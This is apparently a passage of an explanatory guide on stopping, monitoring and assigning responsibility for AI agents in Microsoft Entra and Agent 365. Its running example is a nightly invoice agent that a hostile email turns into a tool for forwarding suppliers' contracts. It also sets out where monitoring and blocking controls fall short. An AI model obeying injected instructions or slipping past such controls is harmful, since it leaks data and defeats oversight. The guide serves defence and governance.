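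The work at 02:18 is quick if the administrator has the right role. *Users Revoke Access* (2026) describes the steps in Entra's admin centre. The administrator clears "Account enabled", saves, and then selects "Revoke sessions". Doing this for an ordinary employee's account requires the User Administrator role. If the finance manager also has administrator rights, it requires the more powerful Privileged Authentication Administrator role, which the person on call may not have.

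Withdrawing access to services outside Microsoft 365 can take longer. Microsoft warns that Entra can't directly revoke a session that another application has issued. A company can have Entra automatically send such applications updates about disabled accounts, but these typically go out every 20 to 40 minutes. A plugin's connection to an outside service may also have its own refresh token, which someone has to revoke in that service.

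A limit inside the mail tool would work faster than any of this. The invoice run normally needs three messages, so the tool could block anything beyond ten a night. The agent would then have to stop sending by 02:13, before the administrator had signed in.

### Conditional Access for agents

Conditional Access can stop an agent without human intervention. Entra checks the company's policies when an agent requests a token and can refuse the request. According to a March 2026 Microsoft post, this check happens when an agent identity or an agent's user account requests a token, but not during the intermediate exchanges that come first. At that time, a policy could only block an agent, not require a second proof of identity as it can for an employee.

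Microsoft warns in its security guidance that until a company writes a policy, Entra allows every token request from an agent by default. Entra checks the policy when it issues a token, so a new policy doesn't by itself cancel a token the agent already has.

According to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a policy on an agent identity doesn't apply when the agent acts on behalf of an employee, because the employee is the subject of the token. Entra applies the employee's policies instead, so the manufacturer could block the invoice agent by name and find that it still reads the finance manager's mail. A policy for users also doesn't cover an agent's own user account, even if the administrator selects "all users".

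This also limits a company's ability to stop every agent in its tenant at once. *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2025) records Microsoft's advice that companies that don't want agent identities at all use Conditional Access to keep them from authenticating, and optionally block the creation of new ones. During an incident, such a policy would not cover agents working on behalf of employees. The company would have to disable either those agents or the employees' accounts separately.

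Conditional Access for agents also costs extra. In May, Microsoft listed an Entra P1 licence as sufficient, but by August its documentation required Agent 365 (*Licensing Conditional Access*, 2026). Companies now need either Microsoft 365 E7, Microsoft's top subscription, or Agent 365 combined with at least Entra P1 or Microsoft 365 E3. A company without either option can still disable an agent by hand, but can't have Entra block it based on the agent's behaviour.

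### Risk scores and graded responses

Entra ID Protection, which looks for suspicious sign-ins, also monitors agents. It learns each agent's normal activity and flags departures, such as access to unfamiliar resources or a jump in sign-ins. As of May, Microsoft described all of these detections as "offline", meaning that Entra calculates them after the sign-in. They could help block the next night's run, but might come too late to stop the current one.

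Risk detection flags an agent but doesn't stop it. Conditional Access acts on the warning, which is why Microsoft calls the two "operationally inseparable". An administrator can also mark an agent as compromised, which sets its risk to high and triggers any policy that blocks high-risk agents.

On 19 October 2026, Microsoft announced a more ambitious version. Abdo (2026), in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*, introduced it for the company's identity division. Riley (2026), in *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents*, describes how the parts fit together. Each agent has a continuously updated score called Dynamic Agent Risk, based on signals from Microsoft's identity, device, cloud and network tools. The score rises when the agent's behaviour departs from what its user or organisation intended. The response then gets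 stricter in stages:

1. The agent loses the ability to change anything but can still read.
2. Actions with a larger impact wait for a verified person to approve them.
3. Microsoft's software isolates the agent's running environment or shuts it down.

For the invoice run, the read-only stage would be a good first response to a suspected mistake, because the agent could still finish comparing invoices and leave its findings for the manager. The read-only stage is a weaker response to suspected theft, because the agent could keep collecting contracts, and the ReLeak attacks got data out of Copilot without sending any mail.

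Another feature, Dynamic Permissions, would give an agent access for one task and withdraw it when the task ends. Riley reports that the agent could never have more authority than the person it works for. If the feature works as described, it would protect the invoice run better than a risk score, which rises only after the agent has started to misbehave.

Microsoft also announced Guardian Agents, which investigate an agent when its score changes and can contain it on their own, under rules that people set. They would save the six minutes the administrator needed to sign in and trace the messages. But a Guardian Agent that reads the hostile email as evidence is exposed to the same prompt injection.

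Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents* that the new features belong to Microsoft 365 E7 and Project Perception, a security system that uses agents. The risk score moved to preview on 17 November, when Microsoft said it would appear in the admin centres that IT and security staff already use. No independent test of the score seems to exist yet, and Microsoft doesn't appear to have published how often the score misses an attack or flags a harmless agent. A company that tries the preview should treat the score as an additional alarm and keep its fixed limits on the agent.

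### When a false alarm stops the run

An agent's work can change for ordinary reasons, and several of Entra's detections could then confuse a busy night with an attack:

| Detection | What it could indicate | A harmless cause in the invoice run |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar resource access | An attacker is looking for sensitive data | Purchasing has moved its contracts to a new site |
| Sign-in spike | An attacker is using automated tools | Suppliers send 60 invoices at the end of the quarter |
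| Failed access attempt | Someone is trying out a stolen token | A colleague has restricted access to one contract |
| Sign-in by a risky user | An attacker is using the manager's account | The manager has signed in from a hotel abroad |

In its advice on blocking risky agents, Microsoft rates the effect on users as low and says that "legitimate agents are unaffected". That can't be true in every case, since Microsoft also provides a button for marking a detection as a false positive.

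Even a good detector could produce mostly false alarms, because attacks are likely to be much rarer than unusual nights. As an invented example, suppose the manufacturer runs 200 agents every night and the detector wrongly flags each of them once in 1,000 nights. That makes 73 false alarms a year. If there are also two real attacks and the detector catches both, fewer than 3% of its alarms are genuine.

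The harm from a false alarm depends on the agent's job. If one stops the invoice agent, three suppliers get their queries a few hours late. Stopping a payroll agent the night before payday could delay 600 people's salaries. The manufacturer could let the system stop the invoice agent automatically but have it call someone about the payroll agent. An outsider could also exploit automatic stops, for instance by sending hundreds of fake invoices to cause a spike that stops the agent from checking real ones.

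Microsoft recommends starting a blocking policy in report-only mode, which records what the policy would have blocked. If the manufacturer does this at the end of a quarter, it can see whether the policy would have blocked the agent for processing 60 invoices. This test can't show whether the policy would catch an attack.

After a false alarm, the administrator can clear the risk with either of two buttons. "Confirm safe", which Microsoft intends for false positives, also tells the system to avoid flagging similar activity. "Dismiss risk" lets the system keep flagging it. If the alarm was about access to an unfamiliar site, "Dismiss risk" is the more cautious choice, because a real attack could look the same.

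An agent's sponsor, the person a company names as accountable for it, can disable the agent, but only the owner or an administrator can enable it again. This restriction makes sense because a needless stop usually does less harm than a careless restart, but the company should know whom to call before the next run.

### Agents whose owner has left

When the finance manager leaves and IT disables the account, an agent working on the manager's behalf loses its access too. The supplier queries stop, and the manufacturer may not notice for a while. An agent with its own identity instead keeps running every night with nobody reading its results.

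When Microsoft first previewed agent identities in May 2025, it learned that few organisations knew how many agents they had. It warned of "orphaned accounts" as the number of agents grows. It has since added a preview policy under which Entra notifies an agent's owner after 60 days of inactivity, disables the agent after 90 days and deletes it after 455.

That policy finds forgotten agents that no longer do anything. It would never catch the invoice agent, which signs in every night. A busy agent without an owner is more dangerous than an idle one because its access is in use and its instructions are getting old. It might keep disputing prices under contracts that the company has since replaced.

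Microsoft's lifecycle policies, also in preview, fit this case better. A company can require a minimum number of sponsors and have someone periodically confirm that it still needs the agent. If nobody replies within a grace period, Entra can act on the agent. The manufacturer should use a shorter grace period for agents that can send mail outside the company. It should also add agents to the checklist for departing staff, which would deal with the problem on the employee's last working day instead of months later.

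### When one agent has passed work to another

Stopping the invoice agent doesn't necessarily stop an agent it has asked for help. Zhou and Zhang point out that a delegated agent can continue after the first agent changes its plan. If the contract agent has its own token, it may keep searching the contracts site on behalf of an agent that no longer exists. A queued message can also go out after the manager withdraws approval, unless the mail tool rechecks the approval just before sending.

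Cancelling everything the invoice agent started could disrupt other people who depend on the contract agent. Zhou and Zhang's survey includes VERA, a system that treats permissions as a network of links. Suppose the finance manager authorises the invoice agent, which authorises the contract agent, and the purchasing manager separately authorises the contract agent. Cutting the finance manager's link leaves the contract agent available because the purchasing manager's link still leads to it. The contract agent loses access only when no independent link remains.

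For this to work, somebody has to record every link, and each service has to check the record. Entra could keep that record within one tenant. When a supplier's agent is involved, the manufacturer can refuse the supplier's next request, but it can't make the supplier's systems stop or take back what the supplier's agent has already read. Zhou and Zhang note that a stored result can outlast access to its source, so the contract agent's summary of valve prices may still be available after access to the contract has ended.

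### What can be undone

A company can usually recover files that an agent has changed or deleted. Microsoft says Cowork can't delete files or folders in OneDrive or SharePoint, so the main risk is a bad edit, and SharePoint's version history lets the company restore the earlier version. Other agents may be able to delete files, which then normally go to a recycle bin. Finding all the changes is harder. If an agent edited 40 spreadsheets overnight and colleagues worked on ten of them before anyone noticed, restoring the old versions of those ten would also erase the colleagues' work.

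Outlook can recall a sent message only from recipients in the same organisation, so the mistaken €2,000 demand stays in the supplier's inbox. The manager can send a correction and apologise. No such correction is possible for the forwarded contracts, and the company has to work out from the audit log which suppliers to warn. If the agent forwarded passwords or sign-in codes, changing them is the most urgent step.

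Deleting an agent identity during the clean-up can destroy evidence, because it also deletes the agent's user account and perhaps the mailbox investigators want to read. Disabling the agent stops it just as effectively and is easy to reverse.

Once the manager's account is enabled again, the manager still has to sign in and will probably have to reconnect the agent before it can run on its own, because the administrator revoked the refresh tokens at 02:18. Otherwise, the next night's run will fail at 02:00 without a token. The manager should remove the hostile email from the mailbox before restarting the agent, or the agent may read it again.

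## Who is responsible: owners, legal duties and official guidance

Before the agent runs again, someone has to tell the suppliers that a stranger has their contracts. The suppliers will hold the manufacturer responsible, because they signed those contracts with the manufacturer, not Microsoft. It is harder to say who at the manufacturer should answer for the loss, since several people's decisions led to it.

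### Who answers for what

The law mostly leaves it to a company to divide responsibility for an agent among its own staff. A sensible approach is to hold each party responsible for what it can decide:

| Party | What it decides | What it should answer for in the invoice run |
|---|---|---|
| The user (the finance manager) | The task, the schedule and any advance approval | Unclear instructions, and results that nobody checks |
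| The administrator | Which agents may run, what they can open and whether approvals are automatic | Access to 60,000 files for a job that needs 12 |
| The named owner | Whether the company still needs the agent, and how it should change | Outdated instructions |
| The employer | Whether to use an agent for this job at all | Every message to a supplier |
| The provider | The model, the built-in protections and the fixes | Flaws in the product, as far as the contract allows |

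Responsibility for the mistaken €2,000 demand could depend on what caused it. If the amendment to the valve contract was in a folder the agent couldn't open, the administrator should correct the permissions. If the manager told the agent to use only the original contract, the mistake is the manager's. But if the agent opened both documents and used the wrong price, nobody in the company made a specific error. The employer should then bear the cost, because it chose to let software send messages that no person had read.

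An employer can't expect to blame its software when an outsider complains. In 2024, Air Canada in effect argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answer about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger. The decision concerned a small consumer claim and doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but a European court is unlikely to accept the same excuse from a manufacturer.

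Otsuka and colleagues found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents. They add that the EU's AI Act doesn't assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its authorisation. Ordinary contract and negligence law still applies, so the suppliers have a remedy. The gap is more serious when agents from two companies work together. If a supplier's agent gives the invoice agent an outdated price and the invoice agent acts on it, each company can plausibly blame the other.

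### What provider terms say

Microsoft holds Cowork users responsible for what Copilot does on their behalf, and its standard customer agreement limits how much a business can recover from Microsoft. For a subscription, the limit is what the customer paid in the 12 months before the incident, and the agreement excludes lost profits and other indirect losses. Anthropic's and OpenAI's business terms have had similar limits, though large customers may be able to negotiate better ones.

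Suppose the manufacturer pays €30 a month for each of its 600 employees to use Copilot, or €216,000 a year. If a competitor uses the stolen contracts to win a €2 million order, the manufacturer probably can't recover the lost profit from Microsoft, even if a flaw in Copilot caused the theft. Microsoft promises to defend business customers against copyright claims over Copilot's output, but that promise doesn't cover leaked contracts.

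New EU product liability rules treat software as a product. They apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and let individuals claim compensation from the maker if a defect causes injury, damages private property or destroys private data. They don't cover a company's business losses.

### The registry in Agent 365

A company can't hold anyone responsible for an agent it doesn't know about. Agent 365 therefore includes a registry of the tenant's agents. Microsoft says it covers agents built with Microsoft's tools, agents from partner companies and any others the customer registers. By Microsoft's count, organisations registered more than 50 million agents between the launch in May 2026 and 17 November. That number doesn't show how many of the agents do any work, and connecting an outside platform registers its agents automatically.

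For an agent from a connected platform, the registry shows what it is, where it was created, who owns it and which tools it uses. On some platforms, it also shows what people asked the agent to do and whether it succeeded. For agents in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft also lists data sources and permissions. An administrator could therefore see that the finance manager owns the invoice agent and that it can read the contracts site.

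A scheduled prompt in Cowork may not get its own entry in the registry, because Cowork is the agent and the prompt is only one of its tasks. If so, the registry would list Cowork but not a nightly invoice run scheduled in it. A company should check this before it relies on the registry to find unattended work.

By July, Microsoft had added rules that transfer an agent to its owner's manager when the owner leaves, according to Collab365's *Microsoft 365 admins can now reassign ownerless Copilot agents* (2026). Microsoft says that when an administrator reassigns a shared agent, the new owner can edit and delete it and gets the files the previous owner uploaded, while the previous owner loses all access.

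An automatic transfer records a new owner for the agent, but that person may never have heard of it. Entra has a separate sponsor role because being able to edit an agent isn't the same as being accountable for it. The transfer could also give a manager files they were never supposed to see, such as an employee's notes for a complaint about that manager.

It would be safer to block the agent when its owner leaves and unblock it once the new owner has read its instructions and agreed to take it over. Microsoft lets administrators block an agent for the whole organisation without deleting it. Deleting it would also permanently remove its files.

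### Agents that the registry misses

Suppose a purchasing assistant pays for a personal AI agent, installs it on a private laptop and gives it a work password to sort mail. To the mail service, the agent's sign-in looks like an ordinary one by the employee, and the registry has no entry for the agent. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US standards agency, describes giving agents personal and work credentials as a common pattern.

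In May, Microsoft (2026) announced that its security tools would detect OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a user's own machine, on companies' Windows devices. Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI were to follow. By November, a preview feature could mark a managed device as noncompliant if it had an unapproved agent, and Conditional Access would then block that device from company data (Burgerhout, 2026, *Microsoft Ignite 2026*). The assistant's private laptop would avoid this check unless the company also refused sign-ins from devices it doesn't manage.

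An agent running in another provider's cloud may leave no trace on the employee's device. If the employee connected it through OAuth, Entra records the consent, and administrators can stop employees from giving such consent themselves. Neither the record nor the restriction helps if the employee forwards work mail to a private account that the agent reads. Offering an approved agent that does the same job may prevent more unapproved use than another ban.

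### Legal duties in December 2026

| Rule | Status | Does it cover the invoice run? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: human oversight and logs | Applies from 2 December 2027 to most high-risk uses | No |
| EU AI Act: telling people that they are dealing with an AI | Applies since August 2026 | Possibly |
| EU data protection law | In force | Yes, for information about people |
| German commercial code: keeping business letters | In force | Yes, if the manufacturer is German |
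| US broker-dealer records | In force | No |

The AI Act puts duties on deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, but its rules on human oversight and logs apply only to high-risk uses. These include selecting job applicants, monitoring employees and judging a person's creditworthiness. The rules would cover an agent that ranked job applications overnight, but not one that only checked suppliers' invoices.

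For that agent, the manufacturer would have to assign oversight to people with the right training and authority. They would have to be able to intervene and stop the system, but wouldn't have to approve every step. The manufacturer would also have to keep the automatically generated logs it controls for at least six months, which is one to four days longer than Purview's standard 180 days.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A 2026 amendment, part of the Digital Omnibus package, postponed them to December 2027. For AI built into certain regulated products, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

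The Act's transparency duties, which Otsuka and colleagues list as effective from August 2026, are more relevant to the invoice run. The provider of an AI system that deals directly with people must make sure they know it is an AI, unless this is obvious. A supplier's clerk who receives a query in the finance manager's name can't tell that an AI sent it. It is debatable whether one email from a template counts as dealing directly with someone, and whether a manufacturer that builds its own agent becomes its provider. Stating in the template that an AI agent sent the message would avoid both questions.

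### Data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about people, including the names and email addresses of suppliers' staff and the salary files that the agent can open on the manager's behalf. It doesn't cover the price of a valve. The manufacturer has the main responsibility because it decides why and how the agent uses personal data. Microsoft processes the data for the manufacturer and has its own security duties.

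The GDPR requires the manufacturer to protect the data in proportion to the risk and to be able to show that it complies. It also requires companies to allow access only to the data that a purpose needs, so the manufacturer would struggle to justify giving an invoice agent access to salary files. The agent's access would be much easier to justify to a regulator if the manufacturer gave it its own account with 900 files and recorded why it needs them.

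The manufacturer must also notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a leak, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the administrator confirms the theft of contracts at 02:16 on a Saturday, the deadline is 02:16 on Tuesday. Time that passes before the company becomes aware of the leak, such as overnight, doesn't count. But a company that takes weeks to notice may have to explain why its security was so weak.

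### Record-keeping rules

Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission requires broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for clients or themselves, to keep their business communications for at least three years. The records must be easy to access for the first two years. Firms can either store them in a form that nobody can overwrite or keep an audit trail that lets them recreate the original if someone changes or deletes a record.

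If a broker's AI agent emails a client at night, the firm should keep that email as it would an employee's. The rule is less clear on whether the firm should also keep the agent's prompts and the list of files it opened. Without those records, the firm could still have the email three years later but be unable to explain why the agent sent it.

The rule doesn't apply to a manufacturer that buys valves. But Germany's commercial code requires businesses to keep copies of sent business letters for six years, and an emailed query about an invoice would normally count as one. A German manufacturer can't let these emails expire with the rest of the mailbox.

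### Official guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance from six agencies in five countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). CISA (2026) announced the guidance on 1 May.

One of its scenarios resembles the invoice run. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only at launch. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, changes contracts and approves payments. The log looks normal because a trusted agent carried out each action. An attacker could do less with the invoice agent because it can't approve payments, but the manufacturer could easily make the same mistake of not reviewing the agent's permissions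 after launch.

The agencies advise companies to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The NCSC's blog post on the guidance, which New Business reprinted, also tells organisations to start small and apply established security controls from the beginning. An agent that acts on the finance manager's behalf is hard to justify under this advice because it can open so much sensitive material. An agent with its own account and the restricted query tool comes closer to following the advice, although it still reads confidential prices.

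NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is at an earlier stage. In February, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published a draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), that consists mostly of questions. One is how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. The planned project covers agents inside a company but not agents from untrusted outside sources.

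The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The NCCoE is still inviting comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which the page now uses in place of "AI".) In September, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. A blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October, but the NCCoE has not yet published its planned practice guide, which is meant to include worked examples that companies could copy.

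| | Joint guidance | NIST |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The minimum access for the task, with a check on every request | Short-lived, narrowly scoped credentials, but no settled method for finding the minimum |
| Human approval | A person approves high-impact actions, and people decide which actions those are | Approval helps, but too many requests teach people to click "allow" |
| Logging | Record prompts, tool calls and decisions, and give agents no write access to the logs | Open questions about tamper-proof logs and how to link each action to a person's authorisation |

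The agencies and NIST agree on narrow access and differ most on human approval. The agencies want a person to check the agent's work wherever a mistake would do serious harm, such as when data leaves the network. If a company applied that example literally, a person would have to approve every supplier query, and the manager would again face a queue of drafts each morning. NIST warns of "consent fatigue" and compares it to attacks in which criminals keep sending sign-in requests to someone's phone until the person accepts one. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands supports NIST's concern.

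The titles also reflect different aims, since the agencies write about "careful adoption" and the NCCoE about "accelerating" it. None of this guidance binds a private manufacturer, but after an incident a regulator or a court could use it to judge whether the company took reasonable care.

### An employee or a tool?

Many companies that build identity systems want agents to have their own accounts, as employees do. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises what they told NIST. Okta asked for "first-class digital identities", Ericsson described agents as "new insiders", and Cloudflare and the OpenID Foundation also favoured separate identities. Okta and Cloudflare sell access management products, so they would profit from millions of new accounts. Their case is still good, because separate accounts make the log clearer and let an administrator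 stop an agent without locking out an employee.

The opposing view is that an agent is a tool, and that one person should answer for what it does, as a driver does for a company car. The law is closer to this view. An agent can't pay damages or lose its job, and Otsuka and colleagues point out that it has no legal personhood. An agent that works only through its user's access can't exceed that access and stops when the user's account closes, while one with its own account can collect permissions for years.

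Unlike an employee's account, which stays with the same person, the invoice agent's account could be running a different model tomorrow, with new instructions, or in several copies at once. A manager who trusted the agent in March therefore can't assume that it will behave the same way in June.

Naming one accountable person also scales poorly. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis that found 144 non-human identities for every human one in companies. At that ratio, the manufacturer, with 600 employees, would have 86,400 non-human identities. Most would be service accounts and keys, not AI agents, but even 50 agents per person would make accountability a formality.

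The official guidance combines the two views. NIST wants each agent to have its own credentials, tied to the user or system that operates it, and the joint guidance calls for distinct identities and clear human responsibility. This works for most agents but is harder to apply when an agent starts under a user's access and then carries on alone. In March, a participant asked on the page for an online question session on Agent 365 whether such an agent is still covered by that user's licence (Emily_Perina, 2026). A Microsoft employee replied that autonomous agents "aren't tied to a user's ID", which leaves open when an agent becomes autonomous.

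For the invoice run, the manufacturer could give the agent its own account, make the finance manager accountable for it and name a deputy. Every three months, the manager or deputy would read the agent's instructions and check its access before confirming that the company still needs the agent.
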